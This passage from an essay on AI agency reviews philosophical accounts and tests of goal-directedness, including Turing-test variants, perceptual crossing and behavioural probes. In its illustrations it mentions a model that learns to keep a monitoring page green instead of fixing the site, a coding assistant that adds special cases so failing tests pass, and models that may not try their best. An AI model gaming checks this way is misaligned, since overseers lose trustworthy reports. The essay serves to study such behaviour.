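Barandiaran and Almendros explain how a language model can seem purposeful without having purposes. Its output is "purpose-structured" because people wrote the training texts for purposes of their own. A recipe written by the model runs from ingredients to serving because human recipes do. Further training makes the output "purpose-bounded", meaning that it usually stays within limits that make sense to people. Users add to the appearance of purpose by treating the replies as coming from someone, much as they might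 rehearse a conversation with an absent friend. In their view, the conversation is a genuine experience for the user even though there is no agent on the other side. They reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and describe language models as collective intelligence without agency.

This suits a chatbot better than it suits the shop assistant, which spends the night exchanging messages with software and has no human partner to supply the missing purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for such cases, noting that language automata can give commands to themselves and to each other, and can partly judge whether the results match the command. They consider this the closest such machines come to human agency.

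Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations, which observers define from outside by their end state, from actions, which the agent itself defines. Calling the assistant's repairs "operations" therefore assumes that the assistant has no goals of its own, so the label is not a separate argument against its agency.

### Goals from reward

Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some machines acquire goals through training. The paper begins with Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning must have set up the connection between the thought and the behaviour. For example, a bird might get food by pecking at red pellets. Because one state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, the bird learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action.

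Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also satisfies this theory. It learns to associate a certain internal pattern with pictures of pandas, and so to output "panda". AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it does not seem to pursue anything.

Butlin argues that the difference lies in the kind of learning. AlexNet was trained with supervised learning. After each picture, the training procedure supplied the correct label, and AlexNet's answer did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward signal instead of the correct answer, and its choices affect the situations it meets later.

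His main example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it shifts this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

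Suppose a door leads to a treasure worth 10 points. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the system correct half of each error. The first time it takes the treasure, which ends the game, the error is 10 and its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, it scores nothing, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The system now tends to open the door because it leads to the treasure, although opening it has never earned a point.

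Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and treats it as what makes a system an agent. The system must have learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to how they contribute to later success. DQN qualifies, and it still qualifies if engineers fix its weights after training, because what it learned continues to explain its moves. A program that only plans, using a description of the world that its programmers supplied, does not qualify because it has learned nothing. A system that learned to copy DQN's moves perfectly through supervised training does not qualify either, because its learning took no account of the moves' consequences.

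On the same grounds, Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. Their predictions during training never affected what they read next. But developers now usually add reinforcement learning, and whether that makes a model an agent depends on what counts as one output. If a whole reply is one output, the model gives a reply, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated prompt. This looks similar to learning which of several slot machines pays best, which Butlin does not consider enough for agency because the system's choices do not change the situation it faces. If each token is an output, early tokens affect later ones and the reward comes at the end, so the model appears to qualify as an agent.

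Training a model on long tasks with tools removes most of this doubt, because an early search affects which pages the model reads later, and the reward depends on the finished job. If the shop assistant's model were trained this way, it would be an agent on Butlin's account.

Butlin uses "agency" in a minimal sense and sets aside Barandiaran's 2009 definition as more concerned with biology. The two could therefore agree on every fact about how a system is built and still classify it differently. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes a more ambitious claim, about acting for reasons, only for systems that also search ahead with a model of their environment. Even these systems might not be blameworthy. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems but still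 asks whether such agents can be morally responsible.

Butlin's view has the hard-to-accept consequence that two machines with identical weights could behave identically, and yet only one of them might be an agent because of how it came to have those weights. Butlin accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would likewise not immediately be an agent, although it would presumably behave like the original. On this view, an assessor needs records of a system's training as well as access to the finished system.

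### Are trained goals less a system's own?

Humans did not choose their first goals. Evolution gave us hunger, and our parents taught us to care about honesty or good marks. This weakens the objection to Butlin that DQN's goal belongs to the engineers who decided to reward a high score. Butlin relies on a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, on which a heart's function is to pump because past hearts were preserved for pumping. He argues that learning can establish standards in a similar way, since it preserves behaviour that has the right effects. Wong suggests that human feedback in training resembles the feedback we give children and animals.

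Being designed for someone else's purpose doesn't seem to prevent a creature from having goals. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd and trained them to do it on command, all for the farmers' benefit, but few people would deny that a sheepdog wants to herd. This is a difficulty for the argument that machines, unlike evolved animals, lack goals because developers choose their rewards for the developers' purposes, whereas evolution intends nothing.

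The comparison with evolution is less effective against Barandiaran and Almendros, who argue that a bacterium's goals are its own because it must find food now or fall apart, whatever its history. A trained sheepdog also has needs of this kind, but a language model does not. To answer them, Butlin's supporters would have to show that a system can have goals of its own even if it loses nothing by failing.

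Another difference is that adults sometimes reject what their parents taught them. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a system that creates its own norms could adopt other people's commands as its own, but could also revolt. They suggest that the lack of such agency in current models may be a safety feature.

Some training methods make the source of a norm harder to locate. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, and further training makes it more likely to produce the improved versions. This feedback is closer to reflection than a score is, and the model supplies much of it, but people wrote the principles. Training can also accidentally reward something and so instil a goal that nobody wanted. The designers didn't intend such a goal, but that doesn't make it the system's own in any interesting sense, just as a child's fear of dogs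 isn't a free choice merely because no parent meant to teach it.

No human would be autonomous if strict autonomy required a goal with no outside cause, so it is more sensible to ask what sustains the goal now and whether the system can revise it. For the shop assistant, a user's instruction sustains the goal of keeping the site running, and the assistant can revise its plans more freely than it can revise that goal. It can still have goals in Butlin's minimal sense. Ferreira holds that a system can be autonomous even if its goals came from outside, provided that nobody holds a revocable mandate over it. But he uses "autonomous" to describe a relation of authority, which people can change by signing a document.

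### Why Wong wants both kinds of evidence

Wong thinks that inspecting a system's architecture cannot by itself settle whether the system is an agent. Researchers who take this approach start with something they regard as clearly an agent, find out how it is built and extrapolate to other systems. Their conclusions depend heavily on this starting point. Those who start with adult humans tend to require the ability to reason, those who start with animals often require a central nervous system, and those who start with living things require self-maintenance. Wong calls this chauvinism towards familiar architectures. He argues that we would need a reason why an unfamiliar architecture cannot support agency before excluding it, and that its lack of resemblance to known agents is not such a reason.

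Barandiaran and Almendros have a partial answer. The 2009 definition drew on what existing definitions had in common, including those used in robotics and software engineering, and it allows for agents without a metabolism. Each of its conditions also comes with an argument. But their model case is a bacterium, and living things automatically meet the requirement that an agent be at risk of falling apart, while machines hardly ever do. Someone who started from a chess-playing robot might never have thought of that requirement.

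Wong argues that behaviour is not enough either, because people over-attribute agency and because we would stop attributing agency to something if we found no plausible architecture behind its behaviour. But if surgeons discovered unfamiliar machinery in a neighbour's skull instead of a brain, most of us would probably conclude that agents can be built in more ways than we had thought. We would be more likely to decide she was not an agent if the machinery turned out to be Ned Block's list of ready-made replies. So we can use architecture to reject the evidence of behaviour only when we have some idea of which architectures could not support agency, and Wong's own charge of chauvinism implies that we do not know this very well.

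This difficulty supports his conclusion that an assessment needs both kinds of evidence. A training record showing that developers rewarded completed tasks gives reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, but it cannot establish which goal the system learned. A model rewarded for making a website work might have learned to keep it working, or to make its monitoring page show a green light. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the page correctly shows whether the website is working.

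## Tests that extend the conversation

An assistant that learned to keep a website working behaves, most of the time, like one that learned to keep the site's monitoring page green, so an assessor needs to see more behaviour to tell them apart. The standard Turing Test provides only a few minutes of replies to someone else's questions, and several researchers have redesigned it to elicit more. Some versions last longer or change whom the machine imitates, others drop the impersonation, and some use no words.

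A test is more informative about agency if it can detect initiative, such as a machine raising a new topic or returning to an unfinished one when nobody has just asked it to. Imitation games measure how closely a machine resembles a person, and they can penalise initiative, because a machine that raised its own concerns would be easier to identify unless a person in its place would have raised the same ones.

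### A hundred turns of invented conversation

In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) tested whether a model can keep seeming human in a long conversation, without making volunteers chat for hours. In their method, also known as the Self-Directed Turing Test, the model writes most of the conversation itself. They gave each model 100 turns of a real person's messages from a social platform and had it list ten topics. For each topic, the model then wrote both sides of a ten-turn chat between that person and somebody else. A human joined only after these 100 invented turns, for ten more turns.

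The 236 volunteer judges read pairs of conversations but did not take part in them. In one conversation, a human chatted with the real person, and in the other with the model imitating that person. The pass rate is the average share of judges who failed to pick out the machine. GPT-4's pass rate was 51.9 per cent when judges read three turns, 38.9 per cent when they read ten, and 13.3 per cent when the ten turns followed the 100 invented ones. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 51.8 to 7.1 per cent over the same range, and Qwen-110B from 44.6 to 1.1 per cent.

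Wu and colleagues conclude that models find it hard to stay consistent over long conversations. The drop is large, but the method may have caused part of it. By the end, each model was imitating its own earlier imitations of the person, so small errors could build up in a way they might not with a real partner. The models' messages also grew longer relative to the real person's, which a judge could notice without finding any inconsistency. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models still won more than half of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games with real people.

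"Self-directed" mostly means that no human was typing, though the term suggests initiative. The software prompted the model for topics, prompted it again if a dialogue was too short, and cut off any excess. The model did choose the topics and the direction of each conversation, which gave it more latitude than an ordinary test does. But the judges read only the final turns, so they did not see that part.

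### Imitating someone the judge knows

The judges in that study had no special knowledge of the person the model was copying. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator is a friend or colleague of a real person, the target. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the target and an impersonator, then says which is which. They discuss a made-up emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would end the game at once.

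Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three people play, with prize money for whoever succeeded. They then built a system to impersonate one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's private messages, and tested it on 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system played against the real researcher, interrogators picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system took the researcher's place and a friend was the impersonator, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second. The study therefore cannot show that people can tell the system from the researcher, or that the system imitates the researcher better than a friend does.

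In this game, the system has to imitate one particular researcher, not just sound human. To discuss the elephant convincingly, it has to work out what the researcher would say about a problem that probably never came up in ten years of messages. Success would be good evidence that the system can model people, but almost self-defeating as evidence that the system is itself an agent. If the system argues for a helicopter because the researcher would, the researcher's character explains the preference, and a preference that the researcher would never have had counts as a mistake.

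Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish such "personal" agents, which replicate a person, from "personalized" ones, which are tools adapted to a user. A personalized assistant that rearranged its user's travel plans overnight might show far more initiative than a perfect replica, but it would do badly in this game.

### The Generalized Turing Test

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the human target and the human judge with machines. In its Generalized Turing Test, machine B is the judge, called the distinguisher. Its partner is another copy of B half the time and otherwise the imitator, a different machine A instructed to pass itself off as B. B can ask any questions and then answers whether its partner is of the same kind as itself.

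Let p(A, B) be the probability that B answers correctly. Since guessing would succeed half the time, B's advantage is

d(A, B) = p(A, B) − 1/2.

Mitropolsky and colleagues write A ≥ B when A passes against B, meaning that d(A, B) ≤ ε for some small tolerance ε. Suppose B is right in 56 of 100 games. Its advantage is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06, so A passes if ε is 0.1 and fails if ε is 0.05. But the true advantage could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.16, so 100 games are too few to tell whether A passes at either tolerance.

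The advantage also depends on two different skills, rejecting imitators and recognising one's own kind. Each sort of partner turns up half the time, so p is the average of the two success rates. GPT-5.4 rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of it in 36 of 38 games but recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 of 39. These rates average about 0.56, so GPT-5.4's advantage was 0.06, as in the example. Gemini came close to passing, despite being rejected in nearly every game, because GPT-5.4 also rejected most real copies of itself.

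Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine models. In the table, the fooling score is the share of games in which a model convinced others that it was one of them. The distinguishing score is how often a model judged correctly. The Turing score is the average of the two. The last column gives the model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ordinary benchmarks.

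| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Turing score | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
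| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The two rankings differ only in two swaps between neighbours, Opus with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek with Grok. Such close agreement is impressive for a game with no set questions, and it suggests that the Turing score measures something close to general capability. Mitropolsky and colleagues are careful not to claim that it measures intelligence itself.

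Style also affects the results. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that 88.5 per cent of games with any conversation included a question about the partner's identity, style or similar giveaways, while 7.2 per cent relied only on questions of substance, such as science or logic. Opus caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games, but in only 1 of 25 when the instructions ruled out cues of identity and style. Results for most of the other pairings changed less.

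An imitator's success also depends on what it already knows about its target. If every copy of B knows a password, an outsider cannot pass, however capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore tried letting the imitator question a copy of B before the test. Gemini's imitation of Opus, which had been easy to spot, became nearly perfect, but some other imitations got worse, apparently because the imitator caricatured its target.

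### Ranking capability without detecting agency

Mitropolsky and colleagues use the term "interactive agents" in their paper's title and define an agent as any interactive, randomised protocol, meaning a procedure that exchanges messages in turns and uses some randomness. A version of Ned Block's look-up machine that chose at random among its stored replies would qualify. Everything that enters the test is therefore already an agent in this sense, whatever its score.

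Models with high scores may have more agency in some richer sense, but the scores can't show this, because they rank the models in nearly the same order as ordinary benchmarks do. We would expect that ranking whether the game measures capability or agency. To find out which it measures, researchers would need to test a capable system with little agency, such as a chess engine that could hold a conversation, and see where it ranked.

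The transcripts are more informative than the ranking. The interrogator is a model instead of the human used in the standard test, so a model has to decide what to ask, how to follow up and when to stop. In one game, Opus asked Gemini, "Are you performing 'Claude-ness' more than you normally would?" Gemini admitted that it was. Opus considered this admission typical of a reflective Claude model and wrongly concluded that Gemini was one.

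Opus also did better with more turns, catching Gemini in 40 per cent of games when it had one turn and in 90 per cent when it had three or more. The small model Ministral remained easy for Gemini to fool however many turns it had. A judge that chooses its next question based on the last answer shows some goal-directedness, but the prompt supplies the goal, and the Turing score records only whether the verdict was right.

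### Joining a community

Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, thinks that Turing-style tests went wrong by rewarding impersonation. Many birds feign injury to lure predators away, and this is usually attributed to instinct rather than intelligence. A machine might also be intelligent but bad at pretending to be human. Pantsar proposes a community-based intelligence test with three stages. An AI system joins an online community as a new member would, takes part in its work, and is then evaluated. Until the evaluation, the members do not know that they have been judging a machine.

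Pantsar suggests that the system could join a community of mathematicians, writing papers and corresponding about them for "a couple of years". It would pass if nobody had detected it by then. Alternatively, the members could rate each other's intelligence, and the system would pass if it was rated no lower than the rest. Nobody has carried out the test, and Pantsar says there are no plans to do so, partly because of the ethics of placing a disguised machine among people who have not agreed to it.

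The test still involves some deception, because the system needs a human-sounding name, an email address and perhaps a university affiliation. But Pantsar says nobody should design what it writes to fool people. The system would be trying to do mathematics, like the other members. If someone asked whether it was a computer, it would say so, but Pantsar regards a member who asks as already suspicious, so the system would have failed anyway.

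This design would give a machine much more opportunity for initiative than a chat does. A mathematician has to choose which problems to work on, drop those that lead nowhere, and decide whose work deserves a reply. Two years of messages would show whether the system did these things and whether its choices formed a pattern. But none of this counts towards passing. A system that only answered other members' questions could go undetected for years, while one that opened new lines of research might attract suspicion by being too productive. An assessor interested in agency should therefore keep the community and the long record but replace Pantsar's question to the members.

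### Playing as a known machine

*The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) proposes a test in which everyone knows which players are machines. It adapts the parlour game Categories for four to six players, including at least one machine. For each of about a dozen categories, the players write down a word beginning with a given letter. If the letter is F, somebody might offer "flamingo" as a kind of fowl. The players then argue about doubtful words and settle each by majority vote. A word that nobody else wrote earns two points, a shared word earns one, and a rejected word earns nothing. Play might last half an hour or until someone reaches 21 points.

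So the other players are the judges, and the machine passes by winning. To win, it has to think of unusual words, defend them and attack its opponents' words convincingly. Kennedy and Phillips, who propose the game, see it as a small model of how people settle what counts as what, for example whether a new product belongs in an existing category. UCSB, the Californian university where Phillips works, says the aim is to compare a machine's influence, power and credibility with those of people.

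Influence alone is a poor sign of agency. A dictionary can settle disputes in a game of Scrabble, but nobody considers it a player. Kennedy and Phillips accept that machines may gain influence without thinking or understanding as humans do, and they expect machine participants to raise new questions about agency rather than answer existing ones.

The game emphasizes influence, but it can also help detect initiative, because players choose whether to challenge a word like "flamingo". If a machine lets weak words pass when it is far ahead but challenges a similar word when one point would decide the game, it is choosing when to act based on the score. The rules reward such choices, and the other players can see them. This would be evidence of goal-directedness but not of autonomy in the strict sense, because people gave the machine the goal of winning at Categories.

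### Reacting without words

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a version of the Turing Test without language, for robots and animated characters. A person interacts with a machine for one minute using only gestures and facial expressions, then says whether it was autonomous or a human was operating it remotely. The machine passes if most people think a human was operating it.

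Zhang and colleagues ran a first trial without an autonomous machine. Twenty adults each spent a minute with each of six on-screen characters, including a penguin, a robot and a banana. The researchers told participants the characters were autonomous, but a human operator controlled all six through cameras that tracked the operator's face and body. Nine participants believed every character was autonomous, and eight suspected that a human controlled at least one. Four suspected the human-looking character, and none suspected the banana.

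Here people failed to recognize an agent, whereas the usual worry about Turing Tests is that people will see agency where there is none. They had been told to expect machines, which no doubt explains much of the result. Appearance also influenced them, since the same kind of control made them suspicious of a human figure but not of a piece of fruit.

In the trial, participants started 1,111 interactions and the characters started only 58. Over two hours of play in total, that is about nine a minute for the participants and one every two minutes for the characters. Even a character controlled by a human started few interactions, because the participants' task was to test the character and the character's role was to respond. So if an autonomous character started few interactions in this test, one could conclude almost nothing about its initiative.

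*A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (Knorr, Bremer and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test in which participants play a movement game in virtual reality and decide whether their partner is artificial. Like the Turing Test, it compares the machine with a human, and it differs only in using movement instead of conversation.

### A partner and a shadow

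In all of these imitation games, a machine does better the more closely it resembles a person. Perceptual crossing experiments keep resemblance constant and vary only whether the other party responds. *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray et al., 2009) examines how people recognise another person from almost no information.

Two people sit in separate rooms, and each uses a mouse to move an avatar along a line that neither can see. *Multi-Scale Coordination of Distinctive Movement Patterns During Embodied Interaction* describes a version in which the line is 600 pixels long and its ends join to form a loop. Whenever an avatar overlaps an object, its owner feels a touch on the hand, which is either on or off. Each player can meet three objects of the same size: the partner's avatar, a fixed object, and a shadow that copies the partner's movements at a fixed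 distance. The players click when they think they have found each other.

Both players feel it when their avatars meet, but when a player meets the shadow, only that player feels it. The partner has nothing to respond to. The shadow moves exactly like a person, because a person is producing its movements, but it does not react to being touched.

Players did find each other, and most clicks were on target. But *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, which summarises the 2009 results, reports that they were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the shadow. Individual players seemed unable to tell the two apart. They succeeded because both were searching. A player who touches something tends to turn back to it, so if the other player has felt the touch too, both turn back and keep meeting, whereas the shadow soon moves away.

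Suppose, for example, that a player clicks after one contact in ten, whatever the object. If the player meets the partner 60 times and the shadow 20 times, the player clicks six times on the partner and twice on the shadow. Three quarters of these clicks are right, though the player has not distinguished between the two objects.

In real experiments, the difference in the number of encounters can be much smaller. A later study, *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism*, found averages of 96.4 encounters with the partner, 86.0 with the shadow and 62.0 with the fixed object. Movement affected the number of encounters more than responsiveness did.

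Some researchers conclude that recognising another person can partly consist in the interaction between two people, rather than happening entirely inside one person's head. Critics reply that the interaction does not seem to affect the judgements that players express by clicking. *The Feeling Is Mutual* describes a later version of the experiment in which players also reported, after each one-minute trial, how clearly they had perceived their partner. Clearer perception was associated with both players recognising each other, but not with only one recognising the other.

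### Whether responsiveness is enough

Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, connect perceptual crossing with Turing's game. They argue that we experience an interaction when what we do and what we feel fit together, within a short time, as parts of an exchange. When participants in their study interacted with a bot, they judged correctly 70 per cent of the time in the third block of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Corrigendum* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2024) confirmed the 70 per cent figure after a graph had wrongly shown 95 per cent. People can thus learn something about what they are dealing with without exchanging a word, but participants still misjudged the bot fairly often.

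Responsiveness is not enough for agency in any of the stricter senses, since even a light with a motion sensor responds to whoever walks past. In the chat version of the shadow, a user would receive replies that the machine had written for somebody else, and would probably notice within a line or two. Any working chatbot, including ELIZA, would instead respond to what that user wrote. Floridi and Sanders treat interactivity as just one of their three criteria for agency, and the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues also requires the system to have a norm of its own.

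An agent doesn't have to respond every time either. When a player touches the shadow, the partner feels nothing and does not react, but she is still an agent. The experiment detects whether two parties are in contact, and one of them could be a very simple device.

The partner's responses are better evidence. She comes back after losing contact because she is looking for someone. A program that only reversed direction at every touch might move similarly for a while, so a further test could make the search harder or change the aim and compare what each does. Some tests deliberately change a system's goals or put obstacles in its way, but perceptual crossing and the redesigned conversations do not.

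### Where initiative could show

None of these tests gives marks for initiative as such, but several could let an observer see it.

| Test | What the result depends on | Where initiative could show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Directed Turing Test | Resembling a person in the last ten turns | In the invented dialogue, which judges do not read |
| Personal Imitation Game | Resembling someone the judge knows | In proposals that the person would not make, which count against the machine |
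| Generalized Turing Test | Imitating other models and judging them | In the judge's choice of questions |
| Community-based test | Going undetected | In the problems and conversations that the system takes up |
| Participation game | Winning points and votes | In challenges to other players' words |
| React to This | Seeming to be under human control | In gestures that nobody prompted |
| Perceptual crossing | Two players finding each other | In returning after losing contact |

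The Self-Directed Turing Test, the Personal Imitation Game and React to This still measure resemblance. The pass mark of the community-based test does too, although the test's record of the system's activity would be the best place to look for initiative. The participation game comes closest to rewarding initiative. The Generalized Turing Test measures skill at two assigned tasks, and perceptual crossing measures responsiveness.

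An observer who found initiative would still have to ask what produced it. Suppose that in one year a system posts 190 answers to other people's questions in a mathematicians' forum and opens ten new topics. If the scaffold contains the instruction "Start a discussion on the first of each month, except in July and August", that instruction accounts for all ten topics, and the system has shown no initiative by opening them. If nothing in the scaffold or prompt mentions new topics, and all ten concern a conjecture that the system failed to prove in January, they are evidence that it is pursuing a goal, though its training might still explain why.

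## Tests that change the situation and watch the response

Suppose somebody else proves the conjecture the forum system kept returning to, and posts the proof in November. If the system opened its ten topics to get the conjecture proved, it has no reason to open an eleventh. If it was repeating a pattern reinforced in training, it will probably open another one anyway. A tester can arrange an event like this instead of reading the forum and waiting for one.

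A system that pursues a goal should keep the goal but change its means when the situation changes. When the trains stop running, a commuter takes the bus to the same office, whereas a wind-up toy that reaches a wall keeps turning its wheels. In an interaction-based test, the tester or the environment responds to what the system does, and the system's next move is the evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal. A Turing Test is also interactive, but the interrogator can change only the conversation.

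### Equal scores from different behaviour

Two programming assistants are each asked to fix a bug, and both produce code that passes all the developer's tests. One assistant repaired the underlying fault, while the other added special cases to make the failing tests pass. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use examples like this in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* to argue that researchers should study AI agents much as biologists study animals, by observing them, disturbing them and interpreting what they do.

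They put the point formally. Let M be a score and φ a property of interest, such as how an assistant makes repairs. If two systems have the same M but differ in φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement B that differs whenever φ differs. Here, the tester could run both programs on an input that the developer's tests left out. The definition sets a high standard, because confirming that B always differs when φ does requires an independent way of knowing φ.

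Cherep and colleagues evaluate the agent in its environment rather than the model alone. An assistant that compares prices carefully in one online shop may be careless in another, so a test result applies only to that assistant in that shop. We can still count the assistant alone as the agent, just as we would a cat tested in a garden.

They propose three kinds of test and describe earlier work on each, but report no new experiments. In the first, a tester reads a system's whole chain of actions and infers its strategy. They had done this with models that chose among options with several attributes, and could tell models that looked for the best option from those that settled for an acceptable one. The strategies often relied on brittle rules of thumb, which did not always show in the payoffs. In the second, a tester alters the environment. They built software that intercepts web pages on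 their way to a shopping agent and changes details such as prices, ratings and nudges. The agents reacted far more strongly than human shoppers to all of these signals. In the third, a tester puts several agents together, since an otherwise cautious agent may take risks when it has competitors.

The shopping agents responded to changes, but that doesn't show they were pursuing the shopper's goal. If a small nudge can move an agent from a product that suits the shopper to one that doesn't, the nudge explains the choice better than the goal does.

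Continuing to work through a disturbance is also not enough to show that a system is an agent. Cherep and colleagues mention a 2023 study of simulated walking robots in which a simple program moved the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignored the sensors. It was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When noise corrupted the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, but the simple program kept the robot walking. A useful disturbance has to make the fixed rhythm fail, as a wall across the robot's path would.

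### Acting differently when actions have different effects

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt and water would flow past it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) contrast the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit and would choose another price if its customers cared more about cost. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

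Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. The tester can then swap these two chances, either by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten or by making the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. After either change, a mouse that is after cheese should start heading left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

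We learn more from changing the ice than from moving the cheese. A mouse that ran towards the smell of cheese by reflex would follow the cheese to the left, but on slippery ice it would keep heading to the right and usually miss.

The same approach can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the tester gives the mouse cheese whichever square it reaches. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it still adjusts, it seems to want to be in a particular square for its own sake.

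Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and aims correctly, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every agent always chooses its best available policy. Real mice and language models don't always do this. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find agents, but it may also report some that aren't there.

A thermostat fails the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program,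 whose weights no longer change, usually doesn't. This conflicts with Butlin's view that a program such as DQN remains an agent after engineers fix its weights.

Language models are harder to classify because their weights are fixed but a tester can describe a change in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that humans usually pass because we can explain to them that their actions now have different consequences. If a model given the same explanation chooses differently, in a way that suits the new consequences, it has adapted without retraining and appears to meet the definition by itself.

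### Predicting behaviour from a goal

A tester can also compare two explanations of past behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as a device, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. Suppose a tester considers the two descriptions of a robot vacuum cleaner equally likely before looking at the path it took. That path had a probability of 0.2 if the robot was heading for its charging dock and 0.01 under the best device description. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of the agent description, a probability of about 95 per cent.

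The agent description has an advantage when it is much shorter. Describing the vacuum cleaner as a device might require listing what it does from each of a hundred places in a room, whereas "it takes the shortest route to the dock" covers them all. Kenton and colleagues object that this advantage disappears when the system has only one simple choice, such as left or right, because the list is then as short as it can be. They also object that the method is based only on what a system does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, whereas their own test would not because it involves widening the pipe.

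In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a score instead of a probability. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much Dennett's intentional stance improves our predictions of a system. For each level of success the system could achieve at a given goal, they find the behaviour that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts what the system does than random guessing would.

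Take an animal that has to choose between two sides, with food on one of them at random. If it goes to the food with probability p, its score in bits is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. For an animal that finds the food 80 per cent of the time, the middle term is about −0.26 and the last about −0.46, so the score is 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so on their scale the same animal scores 0.19 and one that always finds the food scores 0.69.

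| Behaviour | Finds the food | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the food | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually goes to the food | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always goes right | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always avoids the food | 0% | 1 bit |

An animal that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but supposing it wants food doesn't help us predict it. If the food were always on the right, however, the same animal would score a full bit. The measure can therefore distinguish goal pursuit from a fixed habit only if the tester varies the situation.

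The animal that always avoids the food scores as high as the one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

The measure was tested on simple programs that cross a small grid towards a goal square while avoiding a cliff. The more often a program moved at random, the lower its score. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the score for reaching it, even though the programs played perfectly, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of having aimed for it.

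### Not trying and not being able

A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its own ability a model uses. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

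It equals 1 if the model does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance.

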